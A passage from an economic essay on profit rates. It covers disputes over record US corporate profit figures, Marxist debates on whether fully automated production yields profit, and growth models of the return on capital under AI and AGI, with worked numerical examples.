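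Roberts's $4.3 trillion seems to come from a different series than BEA's $400.9 billion. The BEA figure refers to profits before tax, adjusted to remove the gains firms make when goods in their warehouses rise in price and to replace the depreciation on their tax returns with an estimate of actual wear. Payden's *Profits Of Boom* (2026), a note from an investment firm, puts second-quarter profits on that definition at $4.83 trillion, or 14.9% of GDP, the highest share since the series began in 1947. Roberts's total fits the narrower measure in EconoTimes' *Corporate Earnings Rise to 13.37% of U.S. GDP* (2026), probably profits after tax, which rose from 13.14% of GDP in the second quarter to 13.37%, or $4.42 trillion, in the third.

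Roberts describes the 19.4% figure in two incompatible ways. In a September post, he called it the ratio of profits to sales and separately gave profits as 18% of national income. A month later, in *Labour’s share*, Roberts (2026) described the 19.4% as the share of profits in national income.

When the American press reports record profit margins, it usually means nonfinancial corporations' after-tax profit divided by their gross value added, the ratio described in Fortune's *As inflation soared, American corporations just racked up their biggest profit margins* (2022). Value added is sales minus what a firm buys from other firms, so it is much smaller than sales, and it covers only part of national income. It was $15,753 billion in the third quarter of 2025, according to FRED's *Gross value added of nonfinancial corporate business*. Profit before tax, without the inventory valuation and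 capital consumption adjustments, was $3,561 billion in the second quarter of 2026, according to FRED's *Nonfinancial corporate business*. If value added had grown by another 5% by then, this profit would be about 21.5% of it, or close to 19.4% after a plausible amount of tax.

The adjustments affect how high profits look. In the third quarter of 2025, the margin was 18.1% before tax and without the adjustments, but 14.1% after tax and with them. Prices rose at an annual rate of 5.8% in the second quarter of 2026, so firms probably made large gains on their inventories, and a ratio without the adjustments counts those gains as profit. Inventory gains cannot explain all of the increase, though, because the adjusted total also reached a record and kept growing in the third quarter, when inflation had dropped to 2.7%. The Department of Labor (2026) found that nonfinancial corporations' profit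 per unit of output rose at an annual rate of 43% in the second quarter, the fastest since 2021.

Whether the profit share is at a record also depends on whether depreciation is deducted. The Tax Foundation, a think tank, objected that gross value added includes money firms need to replace old equipment. After deducting this, it found that labour received 68.3% of income in 2026, compared with about 69% in the late 1940s and 75% in the 1970s. Roberts replied that 68.3% is still the lowest since 1948. Both are right, but the comparison with the 1970s is more informative. Since then, the share left for owners has risen from 25% to nearly 32%, which would raise the rate of profit by more than a quarter if the output-capital ratio were unchanged.

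A record profit margin does not imply a record rate of profit, because the margin leaves out capital. BEA's rates of return stop at 2024, so the 2026 rate is not yet known, but it is almost certainly higher than the 2024 rate. Adjusted profits grew by 22.8% in the year to the second quarter of 2026. The replacement cost of nonfinancial corporations' capital grew by 3% in 2024 and by about 12% in 2022, its fastest year in the past two decades. Even with heavy spending on data centres, capital is unlikely to have grown as fast as profits. To exceed the mid-1960s rate of 13.6%, however, the ratio of surplus to capital would have had to rise by more than a quarter since 2024, and there is no sign yet that it has.

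Roberts himself expects the boom to be fragile. By his count, technology, finance and energy produced nearly three-quarters of the increase in domestic profits over the year to mid-2026. Energy profits depend on oil prices and financial profits on the stock market. Part of the technology profit comes from selling equipment to other firms. The seller of a $100 million batch of chips books its profit at once, while the buyer spreads the cost over several years. An investment boom therefore raises total profit before anyone knows whether the investments will be profitable.

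### Findings that survive changes of method

The American rate of profit fell between the mid-1960s and the early 1980s. The fall appears whether capital is valued at replacement cost or historical cost, and in both Marxist estimates and the official accounts. The series for the world rate of profit also shows a steep fall over much the same years.

There is no such agreement about a fall since then. Measured at replacement cost, the American rate has risen, recovering more than half of what it lost. The main evidence against a recovery comes from series in which lower inflation pushes the measured rate down, or from comparisons that end around 2001. The world rate, however, kept drifting down after 1980, and Spain's fell substantially.

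The output-capital ratio has fallen for long periods, as Marx's argument requires. But it rose in the United States in the early twentieth century and in Spain between 1960 and 1974, and it has been roughly flat in American corporations since 2007. Mechanisation continued throughout, so although it can lower the ratio, it does not do so reliably enough to support a forecast.

Extrapolating the rate of profit has been unreliable. A straight line through BEA's figures for American corporations in 1966 and 1982 reaches zero around 1998, when those corporations were still profitable.

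## Profit without workers: what theories of value say about full automation

Full automation is the limiting case in which production needs no human labour. If profit comes only from unpaid labour, as Marx held, there can be none when nobody works, however many machines there are. Yet a farm that ran itself could still produce more corn than it used up, and its owner would presumably benefit from the surplus.

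### Marx on machines in the *Grundrisse*

Marx came closest to this case in the *Grundrisse*, a set of notebooks he filled in 1857 and 1858, about ten years before he published *Capital Volume One*. In a passage that scholars call the Fragment on Machines, he described how the division of labour turns a job into a series of mechanical steps, until a mechanism can take over. The worker then stands beside the process as "watchman and regulator", and wealth depends less on hours of work than on science and technology. At that point, Marx wrote, labour time "must cease to be its measure", and "production based on exchange value breaks down". (Exchange value is what a good fetches in trade for other goods.)

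Marx called capital "the moving contradiction" because it presses labour time towards a minimum while keeping labour time as the only measure and source of wealth. He was hopeful that workers would take over the surplus and that society would measure its wealth in free time. But the factory he described still has workers watching over the machines, and he did not conclude that machines create value. Against that idea, he borrowed an argument from the pamphlet *Labour Defended* that someone who builds a road may share in the profits of someone who uses it, but the road itself can't.

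The philosopher George Caffentzis (2008), in *From the Grundrisse to Capital and Beyond*, pointed out that this passage conflicts with the falling rate of profit, which Marx, in the same notebooks, called the most important law of political economy. Marx's rate of profit is a ratio between two amounts of labour time, so it loses its meaning if labour time no longer measures value. Caffentzis found that the falling rate became central to *Capital*, while the idea that labour time would stop measuring wealth disappeared from it. Spence (2019), in *Marx against Marx*, also considers the passage inconsistent with the rest of Marx's thought.

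Caffentzis holds that machines cannot create value. In an essay quoted in the blog post *"End of work" literature; "counteracting causes"* (2010), he argued that every worker whom a machine permanently replaces reduces the total surplus available to capitalists as a class. A firm with hardly any workers can still be profitable. His example is a nuclear power station, which earns the average rate of profit on an enormous investment because competition redistributes the surplus that workers produce in places like sweatshops. Automation also leaves people looking for work, and new industries employ them with little equipment. Caffentzis therefore expected the gap between the most and least mechanised industries to keep widening, which would give capitalists a way to escape the falling rate of profit.

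In *Why Machines Cannot Create Value*, Caffentzis added that working hours and the number of wage workers in the United States had grown since 1973–74. This is good evidence that machines had not made workers unnecessary, but it can't show what would happen if they did.

### A corn economy without labour

The corn economy from the discussion of Okishio's theorem makes a cleaner test. Suppose that growing one unit of corn takes 0.7 units of corn and no labour. Corn here stands for everything the economy uses, including robots, electricity and the machines that make robots. A unit's labour value is the labour already in the corn that goes into it, plus the labour people add this year:

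labour value = 0.7 × labour value + 0

The only solution is zero. But an owner who plants 70 units harvests 100, and ends the year with 43% more corn.

The rate of profit in Marx's formula is undefined here, rather than zero, because constant capital (c), wages (v) and surplus (s) are all zero, and zero divided by zero has no answer. The table shows what happens if the labour disappears gradually, with a wage of 0.3 corn an hour. The columns for c, v and s are in hours of labour per unit of corn.

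| Hours of work per unit | c | v | s | c/v | Rate of profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.167 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 4.7 | 18% |
| 0.1 | 0.233 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 23 | 37% |
| 0.01 | 0.023 | 0.0001 | 0.0099 | 233 | 42% |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | undefined | undefined (43% in corn) |

The surplus shrinks towards nothing, as Marx's theory implies. The seed takes less and less labour to grow, so its value shrinks too, and the rate of profit rises. For the rate to approach zero, machines would have to keep their labour value while the people who operate them disappear. That could happen if people still built the machines, but under full automation other machines build them.

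Kliman values capital at what it cost when the firm bought it, which does lead to zero profit. Suppose a unit of corn is worth one hour of labour at planting time. The 70 units of seed pass on 70 hours to the harvest, and no labour is added, so the 100 units harvested are worth 70 hours in total, or 0.7 hours each. The owner makes no profit, because each year he has 43% more corn but each unit is worth 30% less. As before, the result depends on measuring value in hours of labour. If the price of corn in pounds is stable, he makes a 43% profit in pounds.

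Marx's mechanism also stops working once the labour is gone. Farmers have no wages to save, so a unit costs only the corn that goes into it, and a technique is cheaper only if it uses less corn. If farmers learn to grow a unit from 0.6 corn instead of 0.7, the rate of profit rises from 43% to 67%. Rising wages can't lower it either. It could still fall for Ricardo's reason, because a harvest that grows by 43% a year doubles about every two years, and farmers will soon run out of good land. On worse land, where a unit takes 0.8 corn, the rate is 25%.

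### Failed theory or different kind of surplus?

The self-running farm can be seen as a counterexample to Marx, since it returns 43% without any labour. Caffentzis notes that followers of the Italian economist Piero Sraffa had already dropped labour as the measure of value. They argued that any good used by every industry, such as iron or oil, would work just as well.

Ross (2023), in *The Relevance of Marx's Value Theory in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, defends Marx by distinguishing a surplus of goods from profit. Ross imagines a robot that works ten hours a day, spending four on its own upkeep and reproduction and six making a widget. Since the robot costs nothing to produce, competition drives the widget's price to zero, so the owner collects a surplus of widgets but can't sell them at a profit. Ross compares this to slavery, since in Marx's theory a slave produces no surplus value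 either. Surplus value requires workers who sell their labour for a wage and buy back part of what they produce.

The robot's six hours are free only if the owner has no better use for them. If the robot can build more robots in that time, nobody will give widgets away while other people are still willing to pay for robots. The price of widgets would reach zero once everyone had as many robots as they wanted. But capital would then no longer be scarce, and Keynes, without relying on a labour theory of value, expected the return on capital to vanish when it stopped being scarce.

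Owners of fully automated firms could also go on trading, competing and comparing their rates of return. Suppose a unit of corn takes 0.5 corn and 0.1 iron to produce, and a unit of iron takes 0.4 corn and 0.5 iron, with no workers in either industry. If one unit of iron trades for two of corn, the corn grower spends the equivalent of 0.7 corn to produce 1, and the iron maker spends the equivalent of 1.4 corn to produce iron worth 2. Both earn a return of about 43%. At any other price, one of them would earn more, and capital would move into that industry.

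An economy of robot owners trading with each other differs from capitalism only in having no wages. Ross can fairly say that this is not capitalism as Marx described it, and that its surplus needs another name. But this defends the theory only by definition, and gives up the forecast that the rate of profit will fall to zero. The term "rate of profit" would simply stop applying, and investors would see little difference in their returns.

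### A labour-intensive sector beside the automated one

Most production still needs people, so a partly automated economy is the more pressing case. In *Artificial intelligence and future of capitalism*, the economist Branko Milanovic (2026) starts from Marx's premise that a firm without workers produces no surplus value. He supposes that automation raises demand for work that people do better than AI, or that customers prefer people to do, such as nursing, sport, fine cooking and the best teaching. Businesses that do this work have many workers and little equipment, so they generate a large amount of surplus value, and competition passes much of it to the automated sector.

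He wrote that, as far as he knew, nobody had asked what AI would do to the economy from a Marxist point of view. Caffentzis had made much the same argument about automation in 2008, drawing on Marx's remarks about new luxury industries.

The table puts numbers on the argument, with a rate of exploitation of 100%.

| Automated sector | Labour-intensive sector | Total surplus | General rate of profit | Profit of the automated sector |
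|---|---|---|---|---|
| 900c | 20c + 80v | 80 | 8% | 72 |
| 900c | 40c + 160v | 160 | 14.5% | 131 |
| 9,900c | 20c + 80v | 80 | 0.8% | 79 |
| 900c | none | 0 | 0% | 0 |

In the first row, the automated sector receives nine-tenths of the profit without employing anyone. But sharing the surplus between sectors does not raise the average rate of profit. That rate stays up only if the labour-intensive sector grows about as fast as the capital in the automated one, as the first and third rows show. Milanovic recognises this and expects the rate to tend to zero if automation takes over everything.

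Such growth also depends on taste. Milanovic thinks people will always care more about a human ice-skater than an equally graceful artificial one. A reader replied to his post that this preference dates from a time when all performances were human. Children who grow up with AI-generated music and writing may not share it, and demand for human work would then shrink from one generation to the next.

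All the figures in the table assume that the automated sector's equipment keeps its labour value, which means that people still build it. If that sector builds its own equipment, as the corn farm does, it no longer depends on anyone else's surplus. Because the farm returns 43% without workers, nobody will invest in anything that returns less, so a bar that spends 10 corn on wages and drinks has to take in 14.3. If all the bars closed, the farm would still return 43%. Milanovic's conclusion therefore holds as long as people build the machines that automated factories buy, but fails once machines build them.

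### Who would buy the output?

Milanovic's second argument does not depend on Marx. Fully automated firms pay no wages, so it is unclear who could buy what they make. He expects weak demand to push the rate of profit to zero, or close to it, unless governments redistribute a great deal of income to people who don't work.

Nicolas Villarreal, who writes for the Marxist magazine *Cosmonaut*, replied in the comments that profits can survive without wages. He relied on a result by the Polish economist Michał Kalecki, which he explains in *The Capitalist in the 21st Century* (2026). In an economy without government or foreign trade, all income is either wages or profit, and all spending is workers' consumption, owners' consumption or investment. If workers spend everything they earn, wages and workers' consumption cancel out, leaving

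profit = investment + owners' consumption

This equation can hold even when wages are zero. On the automated farms, owners plant 70 units and harvest 100. They can use the whole harvest by eating 20 and planting 80. Their profit of 30 then equals the 20 they eat plus the 10 they add to their capital.

Suppose instead that the owners sell corn to each other for money, want only 5 units to eat, and see no reason to plant more than 70. They buy 75 units, and 25 go unsold. Their profit is 5 on a capital of 70, or 7%, though the farms are as productive as before. Kalecki's fuller equation also adds government deficits to profit, and such deficits could fund the redistribution Milanovic has in mind. If a government borrowed enough from the owners to buy the other 25 units for people without jobs, profit would return to 30.

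So the lack of wages does not by itself destroy demand. Demand falls short if owners try to save more than they invest, which may well happen while wages are disappearing and owners have yet to change their habits. Villarreal accepts that there would be an initial shock. Kalecki's equation can't be used to determine whether owners would eventually spend enough, because it is an accounting identity.

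Villarreal also argues that the rate of profit falls whenever owners invest a rising share of their profits. The farms are a counterexample. If owners plant 90 units instead of 80, the next harvest is proportionally larger, and the rate stays at 43%. His calculation leaves out the extra output from the investment.

### Could an AI system count as a worker?

The discussion so far has treated AI as machinery. Some Marxists think that a sufficiently capable system would count as "living labour", as human workers do. Marx's formula gives different results for the same firm depending on how AI is classified. Suppose a firm has no human employees and invests 80 in buildings and equipment and 20 in running AI agents. If the agents are machines, its capital is 100c and it produces no surplus value. If they are workers with a rate of exploitation of 100%, its capital is 80c + 20v and it produces surplus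 value of 20.

Wright (2021), in *Why Machines Don't Create Value*, argued that human labour alone is the ultimate cause of profit. People can work harder or longer for the same pay and think of better methods, whereas a machine only does a fixed set of things. This distinction depends on ability, and Wright accepted that a machine with all of a worker's abilities would create value. One reader objected that even a company running robot taxis hides its human labour, because people have to maintain the cars, rescue them when they get stuck and think up changes to the business. In *Ian Wright Responds on Machines and Value* (2021), Wright agreed that people conceive all machines. The reader's objection is reasonable for a robot that only drives, but it would not apply to machines that also did the maintenance and planning.

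Wright had earlier co-written *Classical Econophysics* (2009), which argued that such "universal robots" would have to form rich models of the world, communicate in a shared language, divide tasks among themselves, plan their work, and deal with people as equivalents. Doing one job well is not enough, and Cockshott and Renaud (2016) make a similar point about animals, whose work is not universal in this sense, and about a robot that folds cloth.

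In *Artificial Intelligence, Universal Machines, and Killing Bourgeois Dreams* (2023), Villarreal concluded that machines meeting these conditions would create value, and guessed that they could exist by 2040. He repeated the date in *Marxism in the Age of AI* (2026), and pointed out that AI had since solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades and broken into real computer systems. Dyer-Witheford, Kjøsen and Steinhoff, in *Inhuman Power* (2019), also treat AI as a kind of machine that Marx could not have anticipated. According to Khreiche's review, they seriously consider machines with general intelligence and the prospect that humans would become surplus. Other Marxists reject the premise. Lohmann, in *Labour, Machines and Energy in Capital's Ecology* (2026), calls it false propaganda that scaling up current systems might produce general intelligence.

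Ross objects that Marx never used ability to distinguish workers from machines. Einstein developed special relativity in his spare time while working at a patent office, and his ideas later transformed production. In Marx's theory, Ross argues, only his paid work at the office contributed to profit. Workers differ from machines in their position in the market. A firm buys a machine outright, and competition brings the machine's price into line with what it can produce. Workers own no means of production, so they have to sell their labour for a wage, and the employer keeps the rest of what they make. An AI system that a firm owns therefore doesn't count as a worker, whatever its abilities.

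This seems closer to Marx than Wright's version, but it makes the answer depend as much on law as technology. In *Free Robot Labour* (2026), the philosopher Jamie Terence Kelly rejects what he calls the "Standard Marxian Line" that artificial labour is impossible. According to Hughes's summary of the book in *Free Robot Labour!* (2026), Kelly expects capitalists to have reasons to give artificial workers the right to sell their own labour, as they did with people. An AI that rented itself out and paid for its own electricity would seem to meet Ross's condition, even if it ran the same software as one owned by a firm.

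Even then, firms could manufacture AI workers, which they can't do with people. If hiring out copies of an AI system earns more than the usual return on the cost of a copy, firms will make more copies until the return falls to the usual rate.

Villarreal expects competition from such machines to lower human wages and lengthen working hours, especially if machines that never sleep become cheaper to run than people are to feed and house. He also thinks firms with plenty of cheap general-purpose labour, human or artificial, would have less reason to invest in specialised equipment. If he is right, mechanisation in Marx's sense would slow. With AI counted as labour, c/v would then rise more slowly or fall, which would weaken or remove the pressure that Marx thought would lower the rate of profit.

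## What growth models predict for the return on capital under AI

Most economists who model growth under AI ask what work machines can do and how much one more machine would add to output, and leave aside where profit comes from. In their models, the return on capital depends on what other inputs production needs and whether people can make more of them.

### Moving tasks from people to machines

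Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, treat production as a list of tasks, some done by people and some by machines. Automation moves a task from people to machines. For example, a supermarket with self-checkout tills still has to take payment, but the money it used to spend on cashiers now goes to whoever owns the tills.

Automation always lowers labour's share of what firms produce, but wages can rise or fall. If self-checkout tills save a supermarket a lot of money, it can cut prices, sell more and hire people for other jobs. If they save very little, cashiers lose their work and other workers gain almost nothing. Acemoglu and Restrepo argue that new tasks, in which people have the advantage, have offset automation in the past.

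In the simplest version of the model, buyers spend a fixed fraction of their money on each task. Capital's share of output then equals the fraction of tasks that machines do. If machines go from doing a third of tasks to doing half, capital's share also rises from a third to half.

The effect on the return depends on how much capital people accumulate. Suppose they save 25% of output, output grows by 2% a year, and capital loses 5% of its value a year. (Saving here includes the money that replaces worn-out equipment.) In the long run, saving has to cover both wear and growth, which together come to 7% of the capital stock:

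capital / output = 0.25 / (0.02 + 0.05) = 3.57

gross return = capital's share / 3.57

| Capital's share | Gross return | Return after wear |
|---|---|---|
| One third | 9.3% | 4.3% |
| One half | 14.0% | 9.0% |
| Two thirds | 18.7% | 13.7% |

The output-capital ratio is 0.28 in every row, so the whole increase comes from capital's larger share.

This assumes that people save 25% of their income whatever return they earn. In the Ramsey model, they adjust their saving to the return, so with the earlier figures for impatience and growth, the return would settle at 5% after wear in all three rows. If capital's share were two thirds, capital would have to reach 6.7 times output, and keeping it there would require people to save 47% of output. In this model, automation would leave the long-run return unchanged but produce a much larger capital stock.

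In *Uneven Growth*, Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2022) built a model in which automation increases inequality by raising the return to wealth. Applied to the United States over the past 40 years, the model produces a rise in the return to wealth similar to the one in the data, but hardly any change in the safe interest rate.

### When machines can do every task

As long as some tasks need people, extra machines crowd into the others and each adds less than the last. If machines can do everything, people can put an extra machine wherever it is most useful. Suppose one unit of capital, K, does as much work as one unit of labour, L, and each produces A units of output. Then

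output = A × (K + L), so one more unit of K always adds A

If A is 0.5 and there are 100 units of labour, raising capital from 1,000 to 2,000 raises output from 550 to 1,050, and the next 1,000 units of capital add another 500. As capital accumulates, the output-capital ratio, which is the ceiling on the rate of profit, settles at A instead of falling towards zero. The profit share approaches 100%, so the rate of profit ends up at that ceiling.

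Korinek and Suh derived this result from a task model in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024). They use AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean AI that can do every task a person can. The table uses their formula and starting values to show what automation does before anyone builds more capital.

| Tasks machines can do | Output | Wage | Capital's share | Gross return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
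| 61% | 2.14 | 1.40 | 34% | 16% |
| 70% | 2.54 | 1.17 | 54% | 30% |
| 80% | 2.79 | 0.62 | 78% | 47% |
| 82% or more | 2.80 | 0.50 | 82% | 50% |

The return on capital rises because the same machines are spread across more tasks, leaving fewer for each task. People crowd into the remaining tasks, and their wages fall. At 82% automation, so few tasks remain that some people have to work in automated tasks alongside machines. From then on, a person earns only as much as a machine that does the same amount of work.

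Such high returns lead people to build more capital. Korinek and Suh simulated several scenarios. If machines take over 1% of the remaining human tasks each year, output grows by about 2% a year and wages rise roughly in step with capital income. If machines can do every task within 20 years, wages rise slightly, then collapse before automation is complete, and the economy eventually grows by 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, wages collapse after about three. In both of these AGI scenarios, the gross return on capital settles at 50%, or 40% after depreciation, compared with about 6% after depreciation at the start.

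The 40% return depends on A, which Korinek and Suh set at 0.5. If A were 0.25, the same equations would give a return of 15% after wear and growth of 5.5% a year. Below 0.14, machines would earn too little to cover their wear and compensate people for delaying consumption, so capital would not grow. The model gives a clear reason why the return would stop falling, but it is a poor guide to the level at which it would settle.

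Korinek and Suh also considered computing equipment that can only do newly automated work. When AI suddenly becomes able to do a job, there are few chips to run it at first, so people still do most of the work and each chip earns as much as the labour it saves. As firms add chips, the pay for that work falls. Once chips have replaced everyone doing it, the return on further chips drops sharply, until it is no higher than the return on other capital. This adjustment may take a long time, but very high profits on the first AI hardware don't show what later investment will earn.

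### Growth that depends on computing power

Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, reached a similar result while allowing some work to stay human for ever. He calls work a bottleneck if the economy cannot keep growing without more of it, and gives energy production and logistics as possible examples. He calls other work, such as hospitality or the arts, supplementary because the economy can keep growing without more of it. In his model, AI eventually takes over all the bottleneck work, and output then grows in proportion to compute, the total computing capacity available.

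If a shortage of compute delays automation, the output from an extra unit of compute falls during the transition but levels off above zero. If firms are instead waiting for better algorithms, that output can jump when a breakthrough gives existing chips new uses.

People still earn something in Restrepo's model, because their work saves compute, but no more than it would cost to run an AI system that does the same work. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second and that all the world's computers could eventually perform 10⁵⁴. Labour's share of income would therefore shrink almost to nothing, even though total wages would be at least as high as before AGI, provided that only labour and compute are scarce.

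Restrepo's result is about output per unit of compute, not profit per pound invested. If a chip adds £30 of output a year, its gross return is 30% when it costs £100 and 15% when it costs £200. He takes the growth of compute as given and does not model what chips cost.

### Trammell and Patel on inequality

Trammell and Patel (2025) argue in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that Piketty was wrong about inequality in the past but will probably be right about it in the future. As long as production needs workers, extra capital lowers returns and raises wages, which limits inequality, but full automation would remove that limit.

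Suppose two families start equally rich and live off their capital. One saves 80% of its income and the other 40%. At a return of 4%, their fortunes grow by 3.2% and 1.6% a year, and after 50 years the first family is about twice as rich as the second. At a return of 20%, their fortunes grow by 16% and 8% a year, and the first family ends up 36 times as rich. Diminishing returns to capital would gradually lower an economy's rate of return from 20% to 4%, but constant returns would not.

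Trammell and Patel cite inventors' tendency to save labour as one piece of evidence that labour has been scarce until now. In an economy with 100 workers and 1,000 robots that do the same work, making the robots 1% more efficient would be worth ten times as much as making the workers 1% more efficient, so inventors would have more reason to improve the robots.

They also credit Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz with a similar point about countries. Poor countries can grow quickly today by importing machines and methods for their underused workers. If machines can replace the workers, poor countries lose this advantage, and each country's income per person depends mainly on how much capital it had to begin with.

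The economist Brian Albrecht (2026), in *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, found it plausible that AI will raise capital's share of income, perhaps to 70% or 80%. But for accumulation to push the share toward 100%, he argued, the return on capital would have to stay above depreciation plus the return savers want for waiting forever, no matter how much capital people had built. He added that fast progress raises depreciation by making equipment obsolete. If AI hardware loses 30% of its value a year and savers want 3% for waiting, an investment has to bring in 33% a year before anyone will make it.

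Obsolescence is a bigger problem for the owner of one machine than for the whole economy. Suppose a chip costs £100 and adds £30 of output a year, a return of 30%, which is below Albrecht's 33%. If progress cuts the price of the same chip to £70 the next year, the return on a new one rises to 43%. The price cut lowers the old chip's resale value but makes a new chip a better investment, as long as an extra chip still adds £30. Albrecht doubts that it would, because consumers may value the trillionth chip much less than earlier ones. This argument about diminishing returns seems stronger than the one about obsolescence.

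He also disputed Trammell and Patel's proposal for a global progressive tax on capital. If savers insist on a 4% return after tax, a 20% tax on capital income means capital has to earn 5% before tax. People let the capital stock shrink until it does, and workers with fewer machines earn lower wages. But this argument works only while returns to capital diminish. Under full automation the return is A however much capital there is, so it can't rise to make up for the tax. The tax slows growth instead, as Trammell and Patel acknowledge.

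Other objections are about the premises. According to Slashdot's *Stratechery Pushes Back on AI Capital Dystopia Predictions*, the technology writer Ben Thompson thinks it is contradictory to assume that AI will dominate everything while property law stays the same. He also expects people to create new kinds of valuable work, as they did when farming stopped employing most of them.

### Work that stays human

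If the economy needs more human work to grow, this can hold down the return on capital. Suppose automation stops permanently at 80% of tasks in Korinek and Suh's model. The gross return first jumps from 16% to 47%, as in the table. People respond by building more machines, and the remaining human tasks become the bottleneck again. When capital reaches 4.7 times its starting level, the return has fallen to 14%. That just covers 10% wear and 4% impatience, so people stop adding capital. The wage is then three times its starting level.

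If automation stopped at 95% instead, the return would still end up at 14%, but only after capital had grown to 78 times its starting level. The few tasks still done by humans are enough to bring the return down eventually, though it could stay high for a long time first.

Trammell and Patel point out that returns can stay high even if some human jobs remain, as long as each human service has a machine-made alternative good enough to stop people from shifting their spending to the human version as they get richer. For instance, if people spend a shrinking share of their income on human sport, that work would be supplementary in Restrepo's sense and would not hold back the return on robots.

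### Land, energy and minerals

Scarce natural resources can lower the return even if machines do all the work. Suppose a robot costs £100, produces £30 of goods a year and loses £10 of its value, so its owner makes 20%. Each robot also needs one unit of energy, which is plentiful and free at first. People keep building robots until the robots need more energy than is available. Robot owners bid against each other for it, and the price of a unit can rise to £16 a year before robots earn less than the 4% that savers require. The robots still produce as much as before, but most of the profit now goes to the owners of the energy, as it went to the landlord in Ricardo's example.

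Korinek and Suh added a fixed supply of minerals to their model and got the same outcome. The return on machines eventually falls to the rate of impatience plus the rate of depreciation, while the minerals earn more and more as output grows. Wages also fall to what machines earn, so workers do badly.

The fall may be very slow, however. Korinek and Suh assumed that firms can partly make up for scarce minerals by using more machines, so the minerals always receive 10% of output. In that case, each doubling of the machine stock lowers the gross return by only 7% of its current level. For the return to fall from 45% to 14%, the stock would have to grow more than 100,000-fold, which would take over 80 years even at 15% a year. If instead each robot needs a fixed amount of energy that nothing can replace, the return drops as soon as energy runs short.

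Trammell and Patel report that natural resources, excluding urban land, now receive about 5% of world income and that this share shows few signs of rising. They expect it to reach 100% eventually if people fill the world with solar panels and robot factories, but think it may stay low for a long time. Restrepo adds that AI could help expand the supply of land and energy. Chip factories are also a bottleneck, but unlike natural resources, people can build more of them, so their owners may earn very high returns for a while but not permanently.

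### Models published in 2026

Recent models disagree about the return mostly because they start from different assumptions about saving and about how far automation spreads.

*Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) treats artificial labour as a stock that someone has to pay to build. The economy reaches "breakaway" when saving from the income of machines and artificial workers is enough to maintain and extend automation. Suppose these machines and workers are worth £100, and each year they earn £30 and lose £10 of their value. If the owners save a third of the £30, they can only replace what wears out. If they save half, the stock grows by 5% a year. Even a high return is therefore not enough for unlimited growth if the owners spend most of it.

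*Data-Driven Automation* (2026) adds data to a growth model. At any given level of automation, machines may still need workers, so returns on capital diminish. But as data and capital accumulate, machines can take over more tasks, so additional capital stays useful. In the model, output becomes infinite within a finite time if both accumulate, but growth is limited if only one does. No real economy can produce infinite output, so scarce resources or some other limit would have to slow growth before then.

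*Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) predicts that the return on investment falls even in its most optimistic case. AI makes the economy more productive, households save more, and the extra capital lowers the return on each unit. Households also own the profits from automation itself, so the return on their wealth can differ from the return on new investment. Here it is even lower, because automation costs more than it brings in.

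In *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium* (2026), more AI equipment raises capital's share of income at labour's expense only if the elasticity of substitution between AI capital and labour is above one. This is consistent with Acemoglu and Restrepo, because adding machines to tasks that are already automated is different from automating new tasks. Wages can rise even as labour's share falls.

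*AGI and the Limits of Value Production* (2026) uses Marx's theory to reach the opposite conclusion from Korinek and Suh. It argues that AGI raises the composition of capital and pushes the rate of profit down, unless exploitation rises or new human work appears. Like Milanovic's argument, this holds only as long as people build the machines.

### What interest rates should do before AI arrives

If investors expect AI to make the economy grow much faster, interest rates should rise well before growth does. As in the Ramsey model, people who expect to be richer want a higher return for saving (*Pricing Transformative AI*, 2025). *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023) showed that expecting a catastrophe also raises rates, because there is little point in saving for a future that may not come.

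With the earlier figures, a jump in growth from 2% to 10% would raise the interest rate after inflation from 5% to 21%. If everyone were sure the jump would come ten years from now, a 30-year loan made today should pay about 15% a year.

In the original version of their argument, Chow and colleagues observed that real interest rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low. They concluded that either such AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or financial markets were badly underestimating it.

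Investors may also have thought a jump to 10% growth was possible but far from certain. If they gave it a one in ten chance, the 30-year rate in the example would be 5.3%, compared with 5% without AI. Even at a one in two chance, the rate would be only about 7.3%. A loan is worth most to the lender if growth stays slow, so that outcome has the most influence on its price. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors were not confident of explosive growth, but weak evidence that they thought it very unlikely.

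The kind of growth people expect also matters. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) includes the objection that growth can mean better goods as well as more of them. If people expect to be able to buy a cure in 2040 that doesn't exist today, they have a reason to save more, which would lower interest rates.

In 2025, the economists Isaiah Andrews and Maryam Farboodi studied how American bond yields moved around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024. Long-term yields typically fell and stayed lower for weeks, the opposite of what one would expect if the releases had made investors more confident of explosive growth. The fall may only mean that the releases were less impressive than investors had hoped, or that they made extreme outcomes, good or bad, seem less likely.

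Interest rates could also rise above the return on machines. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) assumes that when AI takes over people's work, the income from that work goes to households in proportion to their wealth at that moment. Everyone then wants to accumulate capital beforehand, even if it earns little in the meantime. Borrowers must therefore pay lenders the ordinary return plus compensation for giving up their claim on AI income. In Maresca's main scenarios, the one-year interest rate rises to between 10% and 16%, compared with about 3% without this competition for wealth.

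The return on AI shares could be lower for a similar reason. *Hedging the Singularity* (Chen, 2026), a paper written almost entirely by AI agents to Chen's specification, treats these shares as insurance. They pay off if AI displaces the investor's other income, so investors will pay a high price for them and accept a lower average return. Higher interest rates would weaken this insurance by making future profits worth less today. A share that pays £4 a year for ever is worth £100 when investors want a 4% return. If AI doubled the payment to £8 but investors then wanted 10%, the share would be worth only £80.

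## How returns can concentrate in a few firms and owners

A firm that rivals can't easily copy may earn a far higher return than other firms. The general rate of profit is an average, so it doesn't show this difference, and growth models usually leave it out by assuming that all capital earns the same return.

Suppose one firm makes software that every business needs and another makes furniture. At first both face competition and earn a 10% return. Then the software firm's rivals drop out, and it raises the furniture firm's bill by 40 a year.

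| | Capital | Profit before | Profit after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software firm | 200 | 20 (10%) | 60 (30%) |
| Furniture firm | 800 | 80 (10%) | 40 (5%) |
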